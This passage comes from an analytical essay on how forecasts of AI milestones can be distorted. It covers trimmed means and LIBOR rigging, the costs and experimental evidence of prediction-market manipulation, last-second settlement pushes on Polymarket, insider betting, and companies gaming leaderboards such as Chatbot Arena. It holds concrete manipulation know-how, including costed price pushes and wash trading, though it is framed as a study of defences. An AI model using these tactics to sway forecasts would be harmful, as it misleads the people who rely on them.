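For squared errors, as in the Brier score, the best forecast also rises in a straight line as the number of yes answers goes from k to n − k, but it stops short of 0% and 100%. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand and honest experts are right 80% of the time, the forecast ranges from 22.5% to 77.5%. The same 60 yes answers then give a forecast of about 57%.

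Both rules stop being optimal when attackers make up too large a share of the panel. In this example, the limit is 37.5% for absolute errors and 44% for squared errors. If honest experts are right only 60% of the time, the limits fall to 17% and 37.5%. Above the limit for absolute errors, the organiser does best to ignore the experts and always give the same answer.

The damage depends on the attackers' share of the panel, not on the panel's size. In the example with 80% accuracy, the regret for absolute errors is 0.20 with no attackers, 0.225 with 10% and 0.30 with 25%. The organiser also has to guess k, the number of attackers, and Guo and Kong show that the harm from a wrong guess grows roughly in proportion to the error.

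Guo and Kong tested 100 honest image-recognition models alongside attackers that always contradicted the honest majority. Their robust rule for squared errors beat both averaging and a majority vote, though the vote was close. When a few attackers answered at random instead, plain averaging beat the robust rule, which was too conservative. The honest models were right about 85% of the time, a much easier starting point than a panel forecasting AGI would provide.

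Guo and Kong also have a negative result that is more relevant to AI timelines. It concerns experts who report probabilities, some of whom know much more than others. Suppose one expert knows that the answer is yes and says 100%, everyone else knows nothing and says 50%, and a single attacker says 0%. The organiser would see the same answers if the truth were no, the informed expert said 0%, and the attacker said 100%. No rule can do better than 50% here, even with thousands of experts. The trimmed mean's guarantee therefore depends on assuming that honest experts are equally well informed.

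### LIBOR, a trimmed mean under attack

Banks spent years trying to manipulate the London Inter-Bank Offered Rate (LIBOR), a trimmed mean that estimated what large banks would pay to borrow from each other. According to HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012), contracts worth at least $300 trillion depended on it.

To set LIBOR, between 6 and 18 banks for each currency stated the rate at which they could borrow each working day. The organisers dropped roughly the highest and lowest quarter of these rates and averaged the rest. Many of the same banks traded contracts whose value depended on the result. Deutsche Bank calculated in 2008 that it could gain or lose €68 million for each basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) that LIBOR or its euro counterpart, Euribor, moved.

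Contrary to common belief, one bank could move the rate even though the calculation dropped extreme answers. *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?* (Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam, 2012) shows how, using the Australian dollar rate for 29 June 2012. Seven banks answered, and the calculation dropped the highest and lowest answers and averaged the other five. If the lowest bank had instead matched the highest answer, 4.03%, the calculation would still have dropped its answer. But it would also have dropped the next-lowest answer, 3.99%, and counted the other bank's 4.03% in its place. The rate would have risen by 0.04/5 of a percentage point, or 0.8 basis points.

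Eisl and colleagues repeated this exercise with the banks' actual answers from January 2005 to June 2012, raising the lowest one, two or three to match the highest. The table shows the average effect in basis points.

| Rate | Banks in June 2012 | One bank lies | Three banks lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian dollar LIBOR | 7 | 1.13 | 3.47 |
| US dollar LIBOR | 18 | 0.45 | 1.50 |
| Euribor | 43 | 0.17 | 0.54 |

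Disagreement among the banks made the rates easier to move, as it does on the wide panel. Three banks could move the US dollar rate by an average of 0.16 basis points before July 2007 and 2.15 basis points afterwards, when the financial crisis had made the banks' honest answers differ more.

Taking the median would have reduced the effect of three liars from 1.50 to 1.14 basis points for the US dollar rate, and from 0.54 to 0.27 for Euribor. The Wheatley Review rejected the median, arguing that a single bank could move the rate further without the smoothing of an average, but the calculations by Eisl and colleagues are better evidence because they use the banks' real answers. However, the median did worst for the Australian dollar when three banks lied, because with three of seven answers false, the median is the highest honest answer. The ordinary mean did best in that case, but only because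 the simulated liars never went above the highest honest answer, which real liars might have done.

The banks' coordination was more elaborate than in these simulations. The CFTC (2012), the US derivatives regulator, found that employees of the Swiss bank UBS tried to manipulate several benchmark rates from at least 2005 to 2010. A senior trader in yen contracts asked UBS staff and traders at four or more other banks to submit helpful rates. Over three years, this trader and colleagues made roughly 2,000 written requests about the yen rate. The CFTC concluded that UBS sometimes succeeded in moving it.

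The trader also influenced banks that weren't part of the scheme. At least five brokerage firms helped, some by sending banks false suggestions of where the rate would settle. Hedgeweek's *CFTC charges ICAP Europe manipulation and attempted manipulation Yen Libor* reports that almost all the banks on the yen panel received suggestions from one of these firms, and that several relied on them. Trimmed means and medians don't protect against this, because they work only if the manipulation leaves the honest answers unchanged. A group could do something similar to a panel forecasting AI progress by circulating a misleading analysis just before a survey.

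Banks also had a motive to lie that required no coordination. During the crisis, a high answer could make a bank look short of money, so UBS managers told staff to "err on the low side". If most banks skew their answers in the same direction, trimming will not correct the result.

By August 2017, nine banks had paid about $8.9 billion in penalties, according to figures in *Financial Market Misconduct and Public Enforcement*. Cases against individuals were less conclusive. British juries convicted Tom Hayes, formerly of UBS, in 2015 and Carlo Palombo, formerly of Barclays, in 2019, but the UK Supreme Court quashed both convictions in July 2025. As 5SAH's *Supreme Court Judgment & Central Legal Errors* (2025) explains, the trial judges had wrongly told juries that a submission influenced by trading interests could not be a genuine assessment of the rate, a question the juries should have decided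 themselves. The ruling shows how hard it is to prove that an estimate was dishonest, though it doesn't show that nobody manipulated LIBOR. An expert who could defend any AGI date from 2035 to 2055 has far more room to choose a convenient estimate than a bank submitting a LIBOR rate.

The Wheatley Review recommended keeping LIBOR but regulating it, moving it to a new administrator and checking banks' estimates against actual transactions. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority nevertheless phased LIBOR out, and its use had ended by 2024, according to LexisNexis' *UK Supreme Court quashes Hayes and Palombo LIBOR/Euribor convictions* (2025). Its main replacements, such as SOFR for the US dollar and SONIA for sterling, are calculated from actual overnight transactions instead of banks' estimates. The review had warned that a few unusual trades could distort such a rate when trading is thin. AI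 timeline forecasts have no transaction-based replacement, because nobody can observe a transaction that reveals when AGI will arrive.

### Losing a minority that knows better

Robust rules limit the influence of a well-informed minority as much as that of a dishonest one. Suppose 10% of the wide panel have worked with an unreleased AI system and know that it will pass a milestone. Their honest reports of 100% move the median from 30% to 33%, the same shift that false reports of 100% would cause.

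The median can lose more accuracy when the minority is right than it gains when the minority is attacking. If the 10% are attackers and the true probability is 30%, the median's expected Brier score is better than the mean's by about 0.004. If the minority instead knows that the event will happen, the mean's score is better by about 0.048. An organiser who cares only about accuracy should therefore prefer the median only if the chance that the minority knows this is below about 7%. If the minority is 25% of the panel, the threshold is about 20%.

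If a government has tied a rule to the published number, a group has much more to gain by moving it, so an organiser might reasonably accept a median that is less accurate but harder to move. Publishing the full spread of answers would at least let readers see that a minority disagreed, and the organiser could ask the dissenters what they know.

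## Can prediction markets be manipulated?

Unlike a median, a prediction market gives people more influence the more money they bet. Someone who has seen an unreleased AI system can bet heavily and move the price a long way, but so can someone who only wants to change the published forecast. Whether the manipulator succeeds depends on how much it costs to move the price and whether anyone else has a good reason to move it back.

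### What it costs to move a price

On large exchanges, traders mostly buy from and sell to each other. Small markets often have too few traders for that, so the platform provides an automated market maker, a program that will always trade at a price set by a formula. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes the basic formula behind Manifold, which hosts thousands of small markets.

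The market maker holds y yes shares, which each pay $1 if the event happens, and n no shares, which each pay $1 if it doesn't. The price of a yes share is

price = n / (n + y)

When a trader spends x dollars on yes shares, the market maker creates x new shares of each kind. It then hands over enough yes shares to bring the product of y and n back to what it was before:

yes shares received = x(n + x + y) / (n + x)

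Suppose the market maker holds 1,000 shares of each kind, so the price is 50%, and the true probability is also 50%. A manipulator who wants to raise the price to 55% has to spend $105.54 and receives 201 yes shares. Those shares are worth $100.50 on average, so the manipulator expects to lose about $5.

A trader who knows the true probability is 50% can now buy 201 "no" shares for $95.47. This moves the price back to 50% and earns the trader an expected $5, the same amount the manipulator expects to lose.

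As with the Brier score, the expected loss grows roughly with the square of the distortion, so a ten-point shift costs about $21. But a trader moves the published price directly, whereas a panellist's false report is averaged with many others. The earlier expert, who gained $60 for each percentage point the aggregate rose, could profitably move the mean of a 300-person panel by only a thirtieth of a point. In this market, the same person could gain $300 from a five-point shift at an expected cost of $5, provided nobody moved the price back.

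### Why manipulators might improve a market

The economists Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argue that other traders will usually respond to a manipulator, and that a manipulator can even make prices more accurate. Their argument has four steps, which *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (2009) sets out as a mathematical model.

1. A manipulator trades to reach a target price, so the manipulator's trades say nothing about whether the event will happen.

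2. Other traders know that somebody may be manipulating the price, though not which price that person wants. They expect to win money from the manipulator on average.

3. The prospect of this profit gives traders a reason to bet more and to gather more information.

4. The extra information can improve the price by more than the manipulation distorts it.

In the model, the manipulator's average target does not affect the price, because the other traders expect it and offset it. If they expect the manipulator to push the price up by five points, they push it down by five. A push of ten points then leaves the price five points too high, and no push leaves it five points too low.

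Hanson's blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* on Overcoming Bias stresses that the possibility of manipulation makes a market better only on average, across everything a manipulator might want and everything traders might know. On any particular day, a manipulator who buys still pushes the price up, so somebody who reads the price that day may be misled.

**Enough informed money.** Hanson and Oprea's own list of assumptions, which a reader quoted in the comments on Overcoming Bias, includes traders who don't mind risk, pay no transaction costs and have no budget constraints. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied what happens when money is limited. They simulated 100 traders and one "whale", a trader with far more money than the others and a fixed, mistaken belief. If traders bet in proportion to their money and to the gap between their belief and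 the price, the price settles where all the orders cancel out:

price error = whale's share of the money × whale's error

The market price is a mean of traders' forecasts weighted by wealth, so like any mean it is vulnerable to extreme answers. For example, a trader with 30% of the money who trades as if a 50% event had a 90% chance would hold the price at 62%.

In the main simulations, the whale's belief was wrong by ten points, and the whale needed about 40% of the money to cause what Smart and colleagues call meaningful error. By the formula, that error is only four points, so a whale who aimed for a more extreme price would need less money to cause it. Well-informed traders profited from the whale, as Hanson and Oprea would predict. But the simulation has a fixed set of traders, so it leaves out the new money and research that are supposed to correct the price.

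Hanson and Oprea also assume that everyone knows how strongly the manipulator wants to move the price. Chen, Gao and colleagues found that if traders are unsure whether someone has an outside incentive, and that incentive is large enough, they can't trust each other's trades, so the price no longer reflects everything they know.

This is also a problem for honest insiders. One reader of Hanson's post asked how a trader with special information could prove they were not a manipulator, since both would make the same large purchase. In 2024, a French trader bet $45 million on Donald Trump on Polymarket, which Smart and colleagues say temporarily pushed up Trump's odds. Trump won, so the trader may have known better than the market, but one outcome isn't enough to show that.

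Suspicion of manipulation can do harm even when nobody is manipulating the market. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) reports an experiment in which managers who suspected manipulation made too little use of the information in prices, and so chose worse policies.

**Early resolution.** Informed traders also need to collect their winnings reasonably soon. The trader who corrected the price in the example put up $95.47 to earn an expected $5, a return of 5.3%. That is excellent over one month and poor over ten years. Suppose traders can earn 5% a year elsewhere and the platform pays no interest on the money they have bet. Someone who is sure that an event has a 50% chance then gains by betting against it only if the price is above

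1 − 0.5 / 1.05ᵗ

where t is the number of years until the market resolves.

| Time until resolution | Price above which betting "no" pays |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% |
| 1 year | 52% |
| 2 years | 55% |
| 5 years | 61% |
| 10 years | 69% |
| 20 years | 81% |

If a market resolves in ten years, a manipulator could therefore push the price from 50% to 69% without giving anyone a reason to hold the opposite bet until then. A trader might still hope to sell earlier at a profit, but that would depend on what other traders do.

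### Laboratory markets with opposite results

Experimenters can test the argument by paying some traders to distort the price. In a 2006 experiment, Hanson, Oprea and David Porter gave some participants a bonus that rose with the median trading price. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) reports that the other traders knew which way these participants wanted to push the price and allowed for it, which made the manipulation ineffective.

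*Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* reports a harder test by Oprea, Porter and colleagues, which added observers who saw only the trading and had to guess whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. Manipulators earned a bonus for each observer who guessed their target value, which was unrelated to the true value. They tried to move prices, but this did not make the observers' guesses less accurate.

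Deck and colleagues suspected that manipulators had failed because their incentives were too weak. In their own experiment, the manipulators knew the asset's true value and controlled a third of the money in the market. They were paid only according to how much money outside forecasters put on the wrong outcome. The eight ordinary traders each had a private clue that was right two times out of three.

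Without a manipulator, the average price correlated at 0.69 with the price that all eight clues together would justify, or 0.59 when the traders had more money. In the session with manipulators, the correlation was 0.02. Forecasters with no previous experience did worse than guessing.

The manipulators also made a trading profit in almost 70% of the periods when they were active, while ordinary traders lost 9% on average. This contradicts the assumption that manipulators lose money, though these manipulators had the unusual advantage of knowing the answer. The experiment also favoured them because each trading period lasted only three minutes and no new traders could join. Deck and colleagues ran just one session of each version, so the exact figures depend on a few dozen people.

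The price did not contain useful information, but the balance of outstanding offers to buy or sell still helped to predict the true value, and the most successful forecasters paid attention to it. Manipulators took part in 57% of trades but made only 22% of the offers.

### Racetracks and elections

Most of the older evidence from real markets suggests that manipulation wears off quickly. In an experiment published in 1998, Colin Camerer bet on randomly chosen racehorses. In this kind of betting, all the money goes into a pool and the odds depend on how much is on each horse. Camerer cancelled each bet after about 12 minutes, and Rasooly and Rozzi report that its effect seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes. Because cancelling a bet removed its money from the pool, the experiment mainly shows that other bettors did not follow Camerer's lead. It is weaker evidence about whether they would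 have corrected a bet that stayed in place.

Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, studied election markets from three periods. On 15 October 2004, a single trader on the exchange TradeSports drove the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 in three minutes. Within three more minutes, the overall change in price was no longer statistically significant. A smaller attack that September lowered the price by 13 points, and the effect took about 45 minutes to wear off.

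If the October trader had bought the shares back immediately, they would have lost more than 10% of the roughly $20,000 they had spent. But the attack was cheap for someone who wanted publicity. Newspapers and magazines reported the fall, and Rhode and Strumpf point out that a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal* would have cost $200,000.

Rhode and Strumpf also collected 3,701 odds from New York's election betting market that newspapers across the country reported between 1880 and 1944. Party officials openly bet in this market and often accused each other of rigging the odds. Rhode and Strumpf found 19 accusations of outright manipulation. In presidential races, the Democrat's price rose by about 12 points around the time of an alleged Democratic manipulation, then fell back within two days. When they included state and city races, the price was still above its earlier range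 five days later. These are only accusations, and some of the price changes may have been honest responses to news.

The third market was the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange where nobody could invest more than $500. In 2000, one of the researchers made 11 planned trades there, using a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to decide which presidential candidate to back. The trades totalled $3,116, or about 2% of all trading. Most took place late in the evening, when few people were watching. On average, they raised the return on the chosen candidate's shares by 4% within half an hour. Half of that increase had disappeared after two hours, and all of it within twelve.

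Some of these trades targeted only one of two linked markets, which covered who would win the most votes and what share each candidate would get. Real news about a candidate should move prices in both markets, but the price in the untargeted market hardly changed. This suggests that traders did not mistake the purchases for news.

Trades are much harder to interpret when nobody knows the motive behind them. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, examined two years of transactions in Intrade's 2012 presidential market, where one large trader bet heavily on Mitt Romney. Rasooly and Rozzi call this an apparent manipulation attempt, but someone who sincerely overestimated Romney's chances could have made the same bets. Nobody can observe what the price would have been without this trader's bets, either.

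### A field experiment on 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi solved that last problem by randomly assigning 817 yes-or-no markets on Manifold to three groups between December 2023 and April 2024. They raised prices by five points in one group by buying "yes" shares, lowered them by five points in another by buying "no" shares, and left the third alone. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

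Manifold's users traded in a play currency that they could buy with dollars but could convert only into donations to charity. Manifold's prices were still well calibrated. The average market in the experiment had 27 traders, and no single shock cost more than about $2.

The shocks created a gap of ten points between the average prices in the two manipulated groups. The table shows how slowly it closed.

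| Time after the trade | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

The last figure is less certain than the others, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 8 points. But because assignment was random, only the trades or chance could have caused the gap.

Rasooly and Rozzi's model offers two explanations for why other traders did not fully correct the prices. First, traders have limited money and dislike risk, so they stop betting before the price returns to its original level. In a simulation with eleven traders, a price pushed from 50% to 55% returned only about 40% of the way. Second, traders may treat the price as evidence and change their beliefs. When the simulated traders fully adopted the market price as their belief, the price did not move back at all.

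Some markets recovered much better than others. The table shows how much of the gap had closed after one week.

| Characteristic of the market | Markets with it | Markets without it |
|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| At least the median number of comments | 31% | 16% |
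| At least the median total trading volume | 31% | 19% |

Only the difference for recent trading was significant at the 5% level. Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign these characteristics at random, so other differences between the markets might explain the pattern. But the pattern does fit the model, because an outside forecast such as the one on Metaculus gives traders a reason to think the market price is wrong, and frequent trading gives them more chances to correct it.

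To test whether people correct prices faster for real money, Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment on 110 Manifold markets that used a currency convertible into dollars, this time with shocks of four points. They spent an average of $15.72 per market. The gap closed somewhat faster, but prices in the two groups still differed on each of the six days with complete data. The faster recovery may have been due to busier markets rather than the money. Among markets with recent trading, 43% of the gap closed in the real-money version, compared with 51% in the original.

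These results seem to conflict with Rhode and Strumpf's, but the markets were very different. TradeSports handled more than $15 million in bets on the 2004 election, and many people were watching when a major candidate's price fell 44 points. A five-point change in a market with 27 traders could easily pass for an honest difference of opinion. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that very large shocks might fade faster because they look implausible. They also think a real manipulator could trade repeatedly in the same market and do better than they did.

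### Wash trading

A manipulator can also trade with an accomplice or a second account. These wash trades make a market look busy or put a chosen price on record, at no real risk to the traders. In old New York, friends did the equivalent by betting with each other at false odds and publicising the bets. Rhode and Strumpf found 27 accusations of such bets or of bluffs, in which a bettor withdrew an offer as soon as somebody accepted it. Neither tactic had much effect on the odds.

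Modern wash traders may do more harm by inflating a market's trading volume, because people often take high volume as a sign of a reliable price. With the market maker described above, and no trading fees, a person can buy 201 yes shares for $105.54 and immediately sell them back for the same amount. This adds about $211 to the volume and leaves the price unchanged. Somebody could repeat it as often as they liked to make a manipulated price look trustworthy. An organiser should give little weight to raw volume and look instead at how many separate people hold a position and how much they stand to lose.

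### What this means for markets on AI milestones

Rasooly and Rozzi included many AI markets in their main experiment but left out every question that would not resolve by the end of 2025. They thought longer-running markets might be easier to manipulate. This ruled out the markets that matter most for AI timelines, such as those on whether AGI will arrive by 2035, so the experiment probably understates how long a distortion would last in those markets.

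Manipulation is a bigger problem when traders agree less about the right price. Racehorses run many times, which gives bettors a fair idea of what the odds should be. AGI has never arrived before, so traders who see the price rise from 40% to 45% can easily believe that somebody has new information. An independent forecast on Metaculus may help, but if Metaculus forecasters also look at the market, a group can move whichever of the two is easier to move and let people copy the change to the other.

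An organiser could try to protect a market by giving the market maker more shares. With ten times as many, a five-point shift would require about $1,055 instead of $106, and whoever corrected it would expect to earn about $50 instead of $5. That might persuade an informed trader to spend an hour on the question. It would not make the long wait more worthwhile, however, because the trader would also have to put up ten times as much money, leaving the return at 5.3%. Paying traders interest on the money they have bet would address the wait more directly.

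Smart and colleagues suggest limiting the size of trades or each person's total budget. Either limit would restrain a single wealthy trader, but a group could stay within it by dividing its money among its members. The limits would also apply to an honest trader with unusually good information, who would then have too little influence on the forecast, as a well-informed minority does when forecasts are combined by taking the median.

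Publishing the average price over a month, instead of the latest price, is a simple defence against sudden attacks. The three-minute crash of 2004 would have changed a monthly average by less than a hundredth of a point. But a small, plausible shift like those on Manifold would keep roughly 70% of its effect, because most of the shift remained at the end of the month. For a thin market on a distant AI milestone, this slower manipulation is the greater danger. An organiser would do better to treat such a market's price as one forecast among several than to let it replace a panel.

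## Changing the measured outcome instead of the forecast

Someone who can change how a question resolves can make a manipulated forecast turn out right. A scoring rule then can't penalise the forecast, and traders can't correct the manipulated price, because both defences depend on the forecast being wrong.

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 50% chance and earns $100 minus $100 times the Brier score. An honest report earns $75 whatever happens. If the forecaster can make sure the event happens, they can report 100% and earn the full $100, so a proper scoring rule pays them $25 more for interfering. In a market, the reward grows with the size of the bet. A trader who holds 10,000 yes shares and can raise the chance of a yes by 30 percentage points gains $3,000 on average, minus whatever the interference costs.

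People can influence the event itself, as when a manager at an AI company delays a model's release until after a market's deadline. They can distort the measurement alone, for example by training a model on questions very similar to those in a benchmark. Or they can learn the answer early and bet on it without changing either. Such bets usually make the market price more accurate, whereas distorting a measurement makes even the official result a worse guide to what AI can do.

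### Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts

On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that paid $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window was at least as high as at the start. A new window opened every five minutes, and the contract settled on a single reading of a price that combined many exchanges. A trader could therefore buy "up" shares and then, in the last few seconds, buy enough Bitcoin to lift the price above its starting level.

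In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) looked for such trades on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. In the median window, people traded about 105,000 of these contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. Bitcoin's price typically changed by only 0.066% in five minutes, so even in such a large market, moving the price slightly at the end could decide the result.

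After the launch, one-sided trading in the final ten seconds was about 50% higher than before any such contracts existed. The increase was about 3.9 times as large in the 6% of windows that were still close to even just before the end. About a tenth of the final price movement reversed within ten seconds, and about a quarter did in the close windows. Prices showed no such reversal before the launch. A reversal suggests that the late traders had no news about Bitcoin's value, though most of the movement did not reverse.

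Dai and colleagues then selected the 10% of windows with the most unusual bursts of late trading. The table shows how often the less likely side won when the burst favoured it.

| Chance of the favourite, ten seconds before the end | Underdog wins, normal windows | Underdog wins, late burst in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41% | 65% |
| 60–70% | 29% | 68% |
| 70–80% | 18% | 54% |
| 80–90% | 9% | 54% |
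| 90–100% | 1% | 34% |

Real news could also cause a burst of trading and change the winner. Better evidence of manipulation came in August 2026, when Polymarket began settling on an average price. From 14 August the average covered the final 60 seconds, so a ten-second push moved the settlement price by only a sixth as much. Extra late trading on Binance fell from 30% in the 79 days before the change to 13% in the 79 days from 14 August, and it was no longer concentrated in the close windows. News about Bitcoin doesn't depend on how Polymarket settles its contracts, so many of the earlier bursts were probably deliberate.

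The profits are harder to estimate. Dai and colleagues identified 821 likely manipulators, who made $8.2 million in the suspect windows over about two months and roughly broke even in the others. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the suspect windows, and professional market makers $0.6 million. The $8.2 million probably overstates what manipulators earned from these accounts, because an account counted as a manipulator if it had traded in at least five suspect windows and made at least $2,000 in them. Among 243,000 accounts, some would pass that test by luck, and lucky accounts would also tend to break even in the other windows.

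The pattern was almost absent from Polymarket's fifteen-minute contracts, which settled on the same kind of price reading. Late trading rose by about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price and no reversal. Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to the longer window, which gives the price more time to move away from its starting level, so a push is less likely to decide the result. That may be only part of the explanation, because if prices move randomly, tripling the window makes a near-tie only about 42% less common, but the rise in late trading was 86% smaller. Dai and colleagues also measured the fifteen-minute contracts before the five-minute one launched, when fewer traders may have thought of pushing the price.

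AI questions usually run for months or years, but they can have the same weakness if they depend on a threshold. The best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. A tenth of a percentage point would have decided a market on whether it would reach 81%, so a company could have had a large effect on the payout by running its model a few more times. If the question is what the score will be, raising it by a tenth of a point changes the answer by only that amount.

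### Betting on confidential information

In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with using confidential company data to bet on Polymarket about which people would appear in Google's list of the year's top searches. According to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, the engineer risked about $2.75 million between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. The Associated Press's *Google Employee Charged with Stealing Search Data* reports that the engineer allegedly placed new bets as the internal data changed.

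These are allegations, and in September the engineer's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). A Google spokesperson told CBS News that every employee had access to the tool involved (*Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*), so a question about a technology company can have a very large number of potential insiders.

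People have also used confidential information about AI companies to place bets. Gizmodo, citing Wired, reports that OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information in connection with prediction markets. The data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, including bets on the release dates of Sora and GPT-5, though this doesn't prove that the bettors worked at OpenAI.

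If an insider knows that a model will come out this month and buys until the price rises from 30% to 80%, anyone who only reads the price gets a better forecast, but the people who sold the shares lose money. Suppose an event has a 50% chance and one trader in five knows the outcome, while the rest buy or sell at random. In the standard trading model that Dai and colleagues use, 60% of buyers are right. A market maker can break even only by selling yes shares at 60 cents and buying them at 40 cents, so ordinary traders lose an average of ten cents a share. Some of them will probably stop trading, which leaves less money to reward anyone who researches the question without inside information.

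To find where insiders are most active, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) examined bets of at least $2,500 on outcomes priced at 35 cents or less. Overall, 14% of these bets won, compared with 52% in markets on military action. Some of those events may have been underpriced, though insider trading is a plausible explanation. The report argues that the risk of insider trading is greatest when a small group decides on behalf of an institution, because many colleagues know about the decision and the public has little evidence. An AI model's release date fits this description well, and some of the people who know the date may also be able to change it.

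Narrow questions make inside knowledge more valuable. In a sample of 56 markets on Israeli attacks on Yemen, a winning $1,000 bet at the average price earned $9,000 in markets about a single day and $1,325 in those covering more than a week. Asking for the quarter of a model's release instead of the exact day gives insiders less to gain, but also makes the forecast less precise.

### Who decides what an AI score will be

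AI companies choose which scores to publish, when to release their models and how to define the risk levels in their own safety policies. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high by the end of 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety policy, so the question could not be resolved. Epoch AI doesn't suggest that the survey influenced this decision, but a company could remove a risk category to void a question it found awkward.

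The respondents also had to guess what companies would be willing to reveal, so a forecaster could be right about what AI would be able to do and still be wrong about the published score. Epoch AI thinks one of the two main reasons the median Cybench forecast was too low is that respondents wrongly expected companies to hide high scores.

A result also depends on which models get tested. The survey's final score on RE-Bench, the machine learning benchmark, came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI says that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 could plausibly have scored higher if anyone had evaluated them.

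Some betting markets on the "best" AI model settle on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* names Chatbot Arena as the source for that market. Under the rules copied in Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?*, the market settles on a single reading, as the original Bitcoin contract did, using the score shown at noon New York time that day.

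*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. To see how much this could help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

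Each score for the identical copies had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is the usual 95% range, the best of 27 identical copies would beat their true score by about 21 points on average, through luck alone. Votes cast after the release should gradually remove this advantage, but not any lead a company gains by picking the version that best suits Arena's voters. The team's simulations are a poor guide to the size of the effect, because the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. The paper discloses that most of the team work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

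None of this shows that a company chose its submissions to win a bet, since publicity is a strong enough motive on its own. But a company's staff also learn from private testing how a model is likely to rank before other traders know it exists.

### Remedies and their costs

Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish every score permanently, including those from private tests, and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. These changes would make it much harder for a company to pick a lucky result. Some companies might respond by submitting fewer models, which would leave the leaderboard less complete.

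An organiser can rely less on any one leaderboard by using several measures. If a question settles on the median of five benchmarks, a company that inflates one score will have little effect. However, more measures mean more ways for a question to become void. If each of the five benchmarks has an independent 10% chance of disappearing before the deadline, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. The organiser should therefore set out in advance how to settle the question with the remaining measures.

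Independent testers can prevent companies from publishing only their best results if the testers publish all their own results and choose models by a fixed rule. But testing takes time and money, and a company can refuse access to a model it hasn't released. A question about the best public model is easier to settle fairly, but it doesn't cover any progress that companies keep secret.

Hidden test questions make it harder to train a model for a particular test. When Singh and colleagues made Arena data 70% of a model's training mix, its win rate on a test based on Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. But outsiders can't check hidden questions for mistakes. The questions may also leak, because a tester who runs a model on a company's computers has to send them to the company. The organiser then has to keep writing new questions of equal difficulty,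 or scores from different years won't be comparable.

Averaging worked well for Bitcoin because attempts to push the price lasted only seconds and cost money to sustain. A monthly average of leaderboard scores would likewise reduce the effect of a brief jump, but not of a lasting distortion, such as the advantage of a model tuned to the leaderboard. It would also be slow to reflect real progress, since the scores of a model that took the lead in the final week would make up only about a quarter of the result.

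Platforms and employers can ban insiders from betting. Fortune (2026) reports that Kalshi gave a two-year suspension and a $20,000 fine to a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast, after finding that the editor had "near-perfect" success on about $4,000 of trades about MrBeast's videos. Such bans are hard to enforce when an insider can use an anonymous account or pass information to a friend.

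US law may not fill the gap. To prove commodities fraud, prosecutors must show that a contract is a "swap", which requires a link to a possible financial, economic or commercial consequence. Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026) explains that a New York judge recently allowed a case to continue against a soldier accused of betting on US action in Venezuela, but postponed deciding whether the contracts were swaps. The Block's *New York federal judge denies Novig's injunction bid* (2026) reports that another judge in the same district found in November that one company's sports contracts were not swaps. A contract on an AI model's release date has a clearer link to business than one on a football match, but a contract on a leaderboard ranking at noon on a particular day could be harder to classify.

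A successful ban also removes accurate information from the price. An organiser could recover some of it by inviting company staff onto a panel that pays modest fees, though their duty of confidentiality would still limit what they could honestly report. It would also make sense to exclude them from questions that their own employer can decide, since they might be able to change the outcome.

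## Who is counted, and how a coordinated shift might be detected

Excluding company staff from certain questions protects a forecast from people who could change the outcome, but it also changes whose beliefs the forecast represents. An organiser can move an aggregate forecast by many years through the choice of whom to ask. A group that wants a different result can try to exploit this by getting its own members onto the panel. When a forecast suddenly shifts, the organiser therefore needs to check who answered before investigating whether anyone lied.

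### Four surveys and their dates

| Survey | Who answered | What the date refers to | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, December 2024 | Recent authors at leading AI venues | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
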